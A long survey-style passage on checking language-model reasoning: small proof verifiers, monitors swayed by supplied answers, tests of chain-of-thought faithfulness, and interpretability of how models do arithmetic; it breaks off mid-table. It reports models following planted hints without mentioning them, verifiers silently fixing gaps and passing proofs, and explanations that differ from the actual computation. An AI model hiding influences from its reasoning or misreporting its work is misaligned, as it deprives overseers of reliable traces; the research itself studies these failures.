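Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on human-graded olympiad proofs. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on correct and incorrect proofs, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini. The smaller models were further behind on consistency, giving the same verdict three times in a row up to 25% less often than the leading models.

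Their main fault was again accepting flawed proofs, which Naik and colleagues say happened in two ways. Sometimes the verifier repeated the proof's bad argument and agreed with it. At other times it supplied a missing justification itself and then passed the proof as if the justification had been there. In the second case the verifier could do the mathematics but did not report the gap, much like the models that solved a corrected version of an impossible engineering problem and marked it "solved".

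To find out whether the smaller models lacked the ability to catch these errors, the researchers used Claude Code to search for better prompts. Under one of these prompts, the verifier repairs the proof and then rejects it if the repair was more than trivial, so the second fault becomes a way to detect errors. gpt-oss-120b correctly identified nearly all of the errors in 140 flawed proofs under at least one of 12 such prompts.

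That suggests the model could recognise most of these errors but usually failed to look for them in the right way. But the 12 different prompts also gave it 12 chances to find something, and with some of them it rejected more than a third of the correct proofs. GPT-5 Mini had written the descriptions of the errors, and the researchers checked only 15 of them. gpt-oss-120b itself decided whether its findings matched the descriptions.

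A second search produced a more balanced system, which checks each proof 12 times and accepts it if at least eight checks pass. On one dataset, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. The prompt mattered for the leading models too. A strict step-by-step prompt cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27 points because it made the model reject many correct proofs. So a smaller model can be enough for proofs of this kind if someone has tuned the prompts and tested them on both sound and flawed proofs.

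### When the checker knows the answer

Evaluators often give a verifier the correct answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps the verifier check the reasoning. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write one solution, in numbered steps, to each of 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had the right answer but contained an error.

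Physicists marked 174 of the solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 marked all of them, with GPT-5.5 arguing against its verdicts. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The two sides agreed on whether the answer was right for 96% of solutions and on whether the solution contained an error for 79%. When both identified a first wrong step, they chose the same one 51% of the time.

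Most of the errors in the 24 solutions with right answers did little harm. Eight were in a line of thought that the model abandoned or later corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic errors that did not affect the result. Only two solutions had a substantive failure in the argument for their answer. One question asked how fitting a mute to a violin's bridge changes a resonance frequency. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases. Amplitude is the wrong quantity, but the answer is right because the mute adds mass, which lowers the frequency. The other question asked how many eigenvalues of an equation lie below 14. The model wrongly took two of them to be identical, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85, but its count was right because both are below 14.

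For these strong models, about 1% of right answers (2 of 154) had no valid argument behind them. This is far below the 26% that Ye and colleagues reported for a small model, although their judge may have counted harmless errors too. The 1% may also be too low, because subtle errors behind a right answer are easy to miss, and the people and models that set the labels knew the right answers.

Eight models then acted as monitors, checking each solution for errors. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also written a third of the solutions. The monitors' balanced accuracy averaged 64% without the true answer and 80% when the prompt gave it and described it as known to be correct. A program that ignored the reasoning and only compared each solution's answer with the true one would have scored 89%.

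Yeadon and colleagues therefore analyzed the solutions with wrong answers separately from those with right answers. In a second experiment, with seven of the monitors, they kept each solution the same but put a false answer in the prompt, again describing it as known to be correct.

| Solutions | Change to the prompt | Change in the share that monitors flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer (83) | True answer added | Up 30 points |
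| Right answer with an error (24) | True answer added | Down 8 points (95% interval: down 20 to up 3) |
| Wrong answer (82) | True answer replaced by the solution's own wrong answer | Down 66 points |
| Right answer, no error (50) | True answer replaced by another model's wrong answer | Up 58 points |

Giving the monitors the true answer helped only when comparing it with the solution's answer was enough to show an error. The monitors showed no sign of improvement on the 24 solutions with right answers, even though the prompt had warned them that a correct answer can follow from a false step. With so few cases, a small benefit is still possible.

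The false answers give stronger evidence, because nothing else about the solutions changed. When the prompt endorsed a solution's wrong answer, monitors flagged the solution 39 percentage points less often than when the prompt gave no answer. In 177 cases a monitor had found the exact first error without an answer, but in 98 of these it passed the solution when the prompt endorsed the wrong answer. Better monitors were not safer, since Claude Fable 5, the best of them without an answer, went from flagging 83% of these solutions to 19%.

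When the false answer conflicted with a sound solution, monitors usually marked a step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong. This happened in 165 of the 199 cases in which a monitor flagged a solution it had passed before. A monitor can therefore name a precise step and give a reason for rejecting it when its only real evidence is that the answers don't match.

Answers certified as correct are often wrong, although it was reasonable for these monitors to rely on the answer because they had been told it was correct. Of the 99 questions Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. An evaluator should therefore have the verifier give a verdict before showing it the answer. Monitors that gave a verdict first and then saw the true answer located the exact first error in 42% of flawed solutions, compared with 38% for those that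 had the answer from the start and 26% for those that never saw it.

### Where the reasoning fails and why

This study's most relevant finding on whether a model lacks a method comes from a small pilot, in which six annotators marked the same 18 solutions before the main experiment. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether the answer was correct 93% of the time and on whether there was an error 86% of the time. They agreed on the exact first error in only 43% of comparisons, and were within one step of each other in 64%.

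The annotators also had to classify the error by type. About three-quarters of their choices fell into two categories, so the label added little information, and Yeadon and colleagues dropped it. As a result, one of the most careful studies of step-level verification has labels for where the reasoning went wrong but not for why. People might still be able to classify errors with better categories or more training.

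In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) had former olympiad medallists and mathematics or computer science researchers mark proofs written by early-2025 models. They saw that some mistakes showed a lack of understanding while others were superficial and easy to fix, but concluded that there are no clear and objective criteria for separating the two. So they labelled visible faults instead, such as circular reasoning or proving a general claim from a few examples.

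*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used ten such labels. One of them, "hidden assumption", covers applying a theorem without establishing its conditions, for example differentiating a function that is only known to be continuous. This is close to a selection error, but the label applies whether the model doesn't know the condition or knows it and didn't check. A language model assigned the labels, and people checked only its overall verdict on each proof. *BioPRM* (2026) trains a verifier for laboratory protocols to predict both a verdict and an error type for each step, but the type still only describes the text.

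A description of the error can still be useful. Wang and colleagues had models diagnose the errors they found in one model's solutions to AIME problems, then had that model retry the 877 solutions with errors. It had originally got 58% of these right. It got 71% right when told only which steps were faulty, and 76% when given the diagnosis and severity of each error. Part of the first gain may come from trying again. The extra five points show that the diagnoses helped, though a good diagnosis can also give away part of the solution. Wang and colleagues caution that their benchmark scores measure only whether the faulty steps are identified correctly, and do not validate the explanations.

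A short example shows why the text alone may not settle the matter. A cyclist rides 30 km to a town at 10 km/h and returns along the same road at 30 km/h, and the question is the average speed for the whole trip. The ride takes three hours out and one hour back, so the answer is 60 ÷ 4, or 15 km/h. Suppose a model writes:

1. Both legs are 30 km long, so they count equally.
2. The average speed is therefore the average of 10 and 30.
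3. (10 + 30) ÷ 2 = 20 km/h.

One careful annotator might mark step 1 as wrong, because the legs don't count equally when they take different times. Another might read step 1 as a harmless remark about distance and mark step 2 instead. A good verifier would reject step 1 or step 2 on the grounds that the cyclist spends three times as long at the lower speed. It would also accept the arithmetic in step 3, which is correct.

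The solution still supports two diagnoses, since the same three lines would appear in either case. The model may lack the method, with no way to find an average speed except by averaging the speeds it is given. Or it may know that average speed is total distance divided by total time but have made a selection error, using a shortcut that is valid only when the legs take equal time.

A second question can distinguish between them. Suppose the cyclist covers 30 km in three hours and then another 30 km in one hour. A model that can divide total distance by total time should answer 15 km/h. One that can only average the two speeds, 10 and 30 km/h, will answer 20 again. The evaluator should ask several questions like this with different numbers, each in a new conversation.

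If the model gets them right, it has the method, at least when the wording makes the times hard to overlook. A reminder to check how long each leg takes may then be enough to correct the original error. If the model keeps averaging the speeds, the evaluator can put the formula in the prompt and see whether the model can use it.

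## Whether the written reasoning shows the method used

The three lines about the cyclist show where the model went wrong only if it reached 20 km/h by the steps it wrote down. Suppose the user had added "I think it's 20 km/h", and the model had adopted that answer and then written three lines leading to it. Step 1 would still be wrong, but the real failure would be deferring to the user, and a reminder to check how long each leg takes might not help.

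An evaluator has to judge the validity and faithfulness of a reasoning trace separately. A trace is valid if each step follows from what came before, and faithful to the degree that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Step-level verification checks only validity. As *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out, a consistent chain of steps could be either real step-by-step reasoning or an explanation constructed afterwards.

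| Do the steps follow? | Did they produce the answer? | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model has the method and used it on this problem |
| Yes | No | The model can write the method out, but it got the answer some other way, which may fail on the next problem |
| No | Yes | The faulty step is where the model failed, though it may be a slip or a missing method |
| No | No | The text contains an error, but correcting it may not change the answer |

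The second row covers a model whose written explanation of an addition describes carrying digits, although its network computed the sum differently. Researchers can't tell which row applies by reading the trace more carefully, so they change something and observe what happens to the answer.

### Planted hints

The best-known test adds a hint to the question and checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used this test to show that models follow hints they never mention. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

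Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger version on 12 reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong option. One hint said a Stanford professor favoured that option, and another was presented as coming from a stolen answer key. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint.

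Faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

The overall acknowledgment rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the stolen key in 79.4% of cases, but they acknowledged a claim about their own earlier answer in only 35.5%.

These rates depend heavily on how the researcher runs the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues. Young thinks the difference comes from his more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and possible updates to the model. He also scored the same traces with a second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models. This raised the overall rate to 82.6% and moved Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place to first. He asked each question only once under each condition,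 so some answers may have changed for reasons other than the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't list everything that affected an answer. The three small models they tested failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where they followed it. Other tests rated many of these traces as faithful, including more than half for some models.

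Zaman and Srivastava then sampled many traces for each question, reasoning that if a trace left out the hint for brevity, other traces should sometimes mention it. With 16 traces that followed the professor's hint, the chance that at least one mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. For hints hidden in data tags or formatting, extra attempts made little difference. These results support their explanation for one model and one kind of hint. But an evaluator usually has only one trace, and that trace is no more informative if another attempt would have mentioned the hint.

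They also found that an unmentioned hint can work partly through the trace. For example, the hint may lead the model to write arguments for the hinted option, which then influence its answer. The trace would show reasoning the model used, but not why the model chose it. This is a serious omission when diagnosing a wrong answer, because the arguments would look like ordinary mistakes about the subject.

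### Cutting and corrupting the trace

The hint test shows whether a model disclosed one planted influence. An evaluator can test whether the written steps affect the answer by altering them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut traces short and asked for the answer early, inserted mistakes, or replaced the whole trace with filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the text.

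Suppose a model solves the cyclist problem correctly, writing that the ride takes three hours out and one hour back, so the average is 60 ÷ 4, or 15 km/h. The evaluator changes "three hours" to "two hours", deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. A model that uses the written step should now answer 60 ÷ 3, or 20 km/h. Checking for 20 km/h is better than checking only whether the answer changes, because the altered sentence could also make the model answer at random.

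If the model still answers 15, it may have reached that answer before it wrote the step, or it may have corrected the mistake and recalculated the time. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that inserts altered reasoning, describes silent corrections, where the final answer is right but doesn't fit the reasoning before it. It also reports that reinforcement learning can make models less faithful, plausibly because the training rewards right answers whether or not the written reasoning agrees with them.

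In the 2023 experiments, the answer depended on the trace much more in some tasks than in others. It depended most on the trace in two sets of algebra and logic questions, which the models may have been unable to answer well without writing out their reasoning. Those models are now obsolete, but researchers still use the technique. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) combines corrupted steps with measurements inside the network to find where in a trace the steps have the most influence.

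That study includes only problems the model answered correctly, which avoids confusing unfaithfulness with failure at the task. But evaluators most want to understand the traces that end in a wrong answer, and the result may not apply to those.

### Making the model unlearn a step

Deleting a sentence from a trace doesn't delete the knowledge behind it. If a trace includes the fact that metals conduct heat, a model can answer correctly without the sentence because it still knows the fact. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore changed the model itself:

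1. The model writes a trace and an answer, and the researchers split the trace into sentences.
2. They train a copy of the model to make one of those sentences less probable, changing only the parts of the network that seem to store facts.
3. They check that the copy still answers other questions as before.
4. They ask the copy for its answer directly, without a trace. If the answer has changed, they count the step as faithful.

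They repeated this for every step and counted a trace as faithful if any step passed. Across four small models and four sets of questions, between 22% and 71% of traces were faithful by this test. In 12 of the 16 comparisons, the rate was higher than for inserted mistakes. Tutek and colleagues treat the rate as a lower bound, because the unlearning may fail, or the model may have a second line of reasoning that leads to the same answer.

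The rate could also be too high. Unlearning a step changed up to about 5% of the answers to other questions. If each of five steps has a 3% chance of changing the answer as a side effect, about 14% of traces would pass by accident. These side effects are too small to explain most of the results, but they make the lower bound less secure.

Volunteers rated how well each step supported the answer, but their ratings correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of making the model unlearn that step. So a step that looks decisive to a reader may have had little influence on the model.

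### Removing shared concepts

A newer test intervenes on the network while it is answering. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into many separate features. They treated each feature as a concept. They recorded which concepts were active when a model answered directly and which were active when it answered after a trace, then removed the shared ones from the direct answer. The measure is the resulting fall in the answer's probability:

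Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared concepts removed)

Removing the shared concepts lowered the probability substantially, while removing the same number of other concepts had almost no effect. But the amount of overlap was a poor predictor of the size of the effect. When the overlap was above the median, the effect was above its median 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some concepts that mattered never appeared in the trace.

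This is good evidence that the two ways of answering rely on some of the same internal features. It doesn't show that the model carried out the steps in the order it wrote them, or at all. For instance, the concept "average speed" could be active and important whether the model divides distance by time or averages two speeds, and the evaluator needs to know which it did.

The concept test and the unlearning test both use only questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without a trace. This makes the two conditions comparable, but it leaves out every problem that the model can solve only by writing out its reasoning, where the trace probably matters most.

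The tests measure different things, so it isn't surprising that their results conflict. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models tended to be less faithful, Wang and colleagues found the reverse within model families, and Young found almost no relationship between faithfulness and size. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that reasoning models generally score better than others, but findings vary with the models and methods. A claim that a model is "70% faithful" therefore means little without the name of the test.

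### Judging a single trace

Most of these tests produce an average over many questions, but a user wants to know about one trace. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 traces by four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experts labelled 605 traces with right answers faithful and 185 unfaithful; for wrong answers, the counts were 189 and 204. If the labels are right, 52% of the wrong answers came with a trace that doesn't reliably show where the model failed.

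The experts could see only the text, however. They looked for signs such as skipped steps, contradictions and one-sided explanations. They classed more than half of the unfaithful traces as "spurious reasoning chains", whose steps don't properly connect to the question or the answer. That is largely a judgement about whether the reasoning is valid. A model that makes a confused argument and acts on it has written a faithful trace, but experts using these labels could easily class it as unfaithful.

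There is some evidence that the labels in Shen and colleagues' data partly measured validity. In that data, unfaithfulness is more than twice as common among wrong answers as among right ones. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) used the model's own probabilities to calculate what share of the information it draws from earlier steps comes from steps it doesn't logically need. They found no consistent link between this share and correctness. Labels that partly measured validity would produce such a difference, but the evidence isn't conclusive because the two studies used different models and questions.

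Shen and colleagues also compared 11 ways to detect unfaithful traces automatically. Asking another language model to judge the whole trace usually worked best, and it did better than altering the steps. But the judge had an advantage because it was given the same text as the experts and could use the same signs. A test that alters the steps might disagree with the experts because it measures faithfulness more directly.

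The judge's average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from about 72 on the two small open models to 52 on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. Much of the fall probably came from having fewer unfaithful traces to find, which also lowered the score for random guessing from about 40 to 25. Shen and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that stronger models write more convincing unfaithful traces.

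*C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) also tests language models as judges, but it uses "faithfulness" in a different sense. It defines a trace as faithful if each step follows from the earlier ones (validity) and no essential step is missing (completeness). A trace could meet both requirements even if the model had copied its answer from a hint.

Researchers took 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, and replaced one step in each with a plausible version that didn't follow. When shown that step and the ones before it, OpenAI's o4-mini noticed the problem 92% of the time, and it wrongly flagged 10% of the original steps. When it had to find the bad step in the whole solution, it chose the right one 68% of the time, and it reported an error in 40% of the solutions that had none. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were worse at finding the step and raised even more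 false alarms on sound solutions.

The judges were also poor at detecting missing reasoning. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps in the middle of each solution, all three judges still gave average completeness scores of about 3 out of 4. A high score from such a judge is therefore weak evidence that a trace is complete, and no evidence that the model used the reasoning in the trace.

### Models trained on irrelevant traces

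A trace often helps a model reach the right answer, which suggests that the model follows the reasoning in it. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this inference with small transformers trained from scratch to find paths through mazes. One group trained on 500,000 mazes with only the correct paths. A second group also received traces of A*, a standard search algorithm, listing each square it examined. A third group received traces swapped between mazes, so each correct path came with a search through a different maze.

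A program then checked whether each trace was a valid A* search of the maze in question. These are the results for one type of maze:

| Training data | Correct paths | Valid traces among the correct paths |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | No traces |
| Paths and their own traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Paths and traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

The models trained on irrelevant traces did slightly better than those trained on correct ones. On a second, cave-like type of maze, they did much better, scoring 89.1% to 56.2%. Reinforcement learning then raised the correct-trace model's score on the caves from 56.2% to 89.1%, even though the share of valid traces among its correct paths fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

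This shows that a trace can come with better answers without describing a sound method. The extra tokens may help by letting the network do more computation, or training on traces may help in some other way. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that people should stop describing such text as thinking.

The implications of the maze experiments for large reasoning models are less clear. The small models were trained only on mazes, and the researchers deliberately taught some of them to write irrelevant text. A large model first learns from human writing, where the words in an argument usually bear on its conclusion. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, so a model pretrained on human language can also learn to write irrelevant traces and still answer well. But they again supplied the mismatched traces, so the experiment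 doesn't show that models ordinarily do this.

There is also evidence that large models use what they write. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, wrong totals in the record led even very large models to make more mistakes. The maze experiments mainly give evaluators a reason to test whether a trace matters instead of assuming that it does.

### When a model has to write to solve the problem

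The strongest reason to expect written reasoning to be somewhat faithful is that a transformer can't carry out a long enough chain of dependent steps without passing results through the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that information moves upwards through a fixed number of layers as the network processes each token. A result from a late layer can return to an early layer only if the model writes a token and reads it back in.

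A model may be able to do two or three additions internally, but not 500 in a row where each depends on the last. If it gets the final total right, it almost certainly used its trace to carry some of the intermediate results. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this need to think out loud from a propensity to do so. On an easy question, a model may write out its reasoning from habit, and nothing in the architecture makes it use what it writes. The hint tests mostly use multiple-choice questions that a model might answer without a trace, so their results may not apply to harder problems.

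An evaluator can check whether a model needs written reasoning by asking the same questions with and without room to write. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, mostly failed at five-digit multiplication without written steps and succeeded with them. But a gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the reasoning is faithful. Lanham and colleagues found that the gain from writing was not strongly correlated with how much the answer depended on the trace, and the maze models became much more accurate with traces that had nothing to do with the maze.

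The argument also shows only that some information passes through the text, not that people can read it. Korbak and colleagues expect that current models, having learned from human language, use words in roughly their ordinary sense. They warn that more reinforcement learning, or training that rewards traces for looking good, could weaken this tendency. New designs could also remove the need to pass information through text. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes models that pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more steps internally. Any text they produce is a readout of that process instead of part of it.

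This argument is less useful for diagnosing errors, because it applies to a model that solves a hard problem, which it could not have done without the intermediate results. A model that fails may have guessed, which requires no intermediate results. A correct total after 500 additions is therefore strong evidence that the trace shows the method used, but a wrong total is much weaker evidence.

When the answer is wrong, an evaluator can instead correct the suspect step and see whether the answer changes. In the cyclist problem, the evaluator replaces the claim that the legs count equally with the statement that they take three hours and one hour, deletes the later lines, and has the model finish the solution ten times. The model should also finish ten times from the original step, since some errors disappear on a second attempt. If it answers 15 km/h only after the correction, the step probably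 mattered. But the correction gives away part of the solution, so it doesn't show that the model could have found the times itself.

### Full traces, summaries and answers

All of this assumes that the evaluator can see the full reasoning trace. In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally gave users only summaries of their newest models' reasoning, while anyone running an open model such as DeepSeek-R1 could read the full text. Companies can change this with any release, so an evaluator should check the model's current documentation. A summary may omit steps that were in the original reasoning or introduce mistakes.

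Korbak and colleagues take no position on whether companies should show full reasoning traces to users. Showing them could let users spot and report problems, but companies might then feel pressure to train the traces to look harmless, which could make the traces less faithful.

Someone who sees only the final answer has much less evidence of how the model reached it. In Young's study, a keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this gap suppression, but many of the answers may just have been too short to mention the hint. Either way, the explanation given with an answer can leave out an influence recorded in the trace.

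## Looking for the method inside the network

A model may solve a problem differently from the way its written steps describe. Researchers with access to the network's internal values can look for the method directly. In principle, this could settle questions that the other tests leave open, such as whether a model that never produces a formula contains it anyway. But the tools are still crude, and their results are easy to overinterpret.

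### Probes, transcoders, attribution graphs and interventions

As a transformer processes a token, each layer takes in a long list of numbers, changes it and passes it on. These numbers are the network's activations, and a single activation rarely represents anything a person could name.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as the answer to a sum, from the activations at one layer. If the probe predicts well on new sums, the activations contain information about the answer.

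A transcoder replaces the feed-forward part of a layer. Researchers train it to give nearly the same output as the original, using a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 6". With transcoders in place, researchers can draw an attribution graph, which maps how strongly the active features influenced each other and the answer on one prompt.

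In an intervention, researchers change some activations or features while the network is running and see what happens to the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used all of these tools except probes on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also showed a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", which suggests the model had partly memorised the pair. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" ones instead, the model answered "Sacramento", which memorising the pair alone would not explain.

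### Why finding the right answer is not enough

A probe may find the correct answer inside a model, but that doesn't prove the model had computed it. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave three-digit additions to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and trained probes to predict the first digit of the correct sum. In the deepest layers, the probes predicted this digit correctly more than 90% of the time, although the model got half of the sums wrong.

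The first problem is that the probe may be calculating the answer itself. Activations that encode 36 and 59 contain everything needed to calculate 95, so a probe could learn to add. Sun and colleagues checked this by training probes to read the two original numbers at an early layer. These probes got the individual digits right 88% to 100% of the time, but probes at that depth couldn't predict the sum, so the probes evidently weren't just adding. The researchers conclude only that the network holds partial, noisy information about the result, which the probe learns to clean up. Their caution is sensible, since a rough estimate of a sum is usually enough to give its first digit.

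A network may contain an answer but not use it, which *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) calls "present but not used". In one of the paper's tests, a probe recovered the correct value on 74% of the trials where the model had chosen a wrong one, compared with about 2% by chance.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, compared the layer at which a probe can read an answer with the layer at which the network can use it. They gave models short Python programs whose result was a single digit. At each layer, they trained a probe to find the result. They also copied that layer's activations into a second run, whose prompt contained the question but not the program, and tested whether the model's remaining layers could produce the result. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe could find the answer an average of 10.7 layers before the model's own layers could, more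 than a third of the network's depth. The gap appeared in all 16 models they tested.

Removing the program makes this a strict test, because in normal use the later layers can still draw on the code. But it is a better test than a probe alone, and it separates failures that look identical in the model's output. Sometimes a usable answer never forms, and sometimes one forms but later layers replace it with a wrong one. The second failure is much closer to having the answer and mishandling it.

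*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) reports that probes trained on labelled sentences scored 97% at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The models themselves, without that training, scored 56% when asked which sentence was better. The probes' score shows that the activations differ between good and bad sentences, but not that anything in the network uses the difference. The paper therefore goes further than this evidence allows when it treats the first figure as the models' competence and the second as their performance.

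Interventions are stronger evidence because they change one piece of information and leave the rest alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports a simple intervention in which researchers took activations from a run where the model wrote out its reasoning and inserted them into a run where it had to answer at once. The answer was recovered in 17% of these transplants in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The activations that worked were evidently in a form the network could use, but most were not.

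An intervention can also mislead, since a large enough change will damage any network and alter its answer. The Dallas experiment is convincing because the swap produced the one answer that the graph predicted. Without such a prediction, researchers need a control. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) uses attribution only to pick out candidate steps, then compares the effect of switching them off with that of switching off other steps at matched positions.

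### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A probe that finds an answer inside a network doesn't show how the network got it. To learn that, researchers have to trace the steps between the input and the answer. Addition is the best-known case where they have done this.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used two parallel processes to add 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the sum, ending in a feature for "near 92". The other dealt only with the last digits, where a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

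The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph showed no sign of it. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them by a separate process. The explanation came after the sum was done, so it couldn't have helped to produce the answer.

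The difference matters when the model makes a mistake. In simplified form, the network picks the number ending in 5 that is closest to its estimate. With an estimate of 92 it picks 95, but with an estimate of 88 it would pick 85. A pupil who forgets to carry also answers 85, so an evaluator who trusted the model's explanation would probably diagnose a forgotten carry. A sum that needs no carrying, such as 32 + 54, can distinguish the two errors. The forgetful pupil correctly answers 86, while a bad estimate could still produce 76 or 96.

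### Arithmetic by many rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had earlier found a model doing arithmetic in a way even less like the school method. They studied Llama3-8B in detail and got similar results for three other models, including the much larger Llama3-70B. For each operation, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to account for most of Llama3-8B's correct answers. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a simple pattern.

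One example is 226 − 68, which is 158. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes all the numbers in that range a little more likely. Others respond to different patterns, such as the first number being even. No single neuron works out 158, but their combined effect makes it the most likely answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

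The researchers tested this by switching neurons off. Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on sums that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and affected other sums less. Removing neurons chosen to fit a particular sum did far more harm than removing the same number that didn't fit it. This is good evidence that the model relied on these rules, though the researchers chose the patterns by eye. They caution that models that split numbers into single digits may work differently.

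Nikankin and colleagues found that the sums the model got wrong had more applicable rules on average than the sums it got right, but those rules gave the right answer slightly less support. They had expected the model to fail when too few rules applied. In these failures the rules together favour a wrong answer, so the error doesn't fit neatly into any stage of a procedure, as a skipped or badly done step would.

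Networks can also learn more orderly algorithms. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out the algorithms it had learned. They then copied the parts that carried out those algorithms into a new model, which used them for both addition and subtraction.

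Claude 3.5 Haiku has a method for addition, rather than only a reliable substitute, if there are conditions under which its procedure always works. The procedure combines an estimate of the sum with the sum's last digit, so it always works when the estimate is off by less than five. The model also reuses parts of the procedure in other tasks. The feature for 6 + 9 was active when the model predicted the year of a journal's 36th volume, which required adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

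The bag of heuristics has a weaker claim to being called a method. Nobody can state a condition that predicts which sums it will get right, and it fails on some sums well within its usual range, so "reliable substitute" seems the better description. But that applies only to answers the model gives immediately. The same model may be able to do column addition correctly when it writes out each step, so it can have the method and still use a substitute when it answers immediately. To diagnose a mistake, it helps to know which of the two the model was using.

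### Detecting errors from the computational graph

Lindsey and colleagues read their graphs by hand, one prompt at a time. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried to detect errors automatically from the shape of the graph. They used Llama 3.1 8B and worked in four stages:

1. They replaced the feed-forward part of every layer with a transcoder that has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at a time.
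2. For each step that the model wrote, they drew an attribution graph showing what had influenced the end of that step.
3. They reduced each graph to a list of measurements, such as how many features were active, how strongly, and how densely they were connected.
4. They trained a classifier on these measurements to tell correct steps from incorrect ones.

The steps came from logic expressions, arithmetic expressions and school word problems. For the first two, the researchers kept a label only if a larger language model and a program agreed on it. They also threw away everything after the first error in a solution.

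The results are AUROC scores. AUROC is the percent chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen incorrect step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect classifier scores 100.

| Task | Best rival method | Trained on the same task | Trained on one of the other tasks | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic expressions | 59 | 76 | 46 and 62 | 65 |
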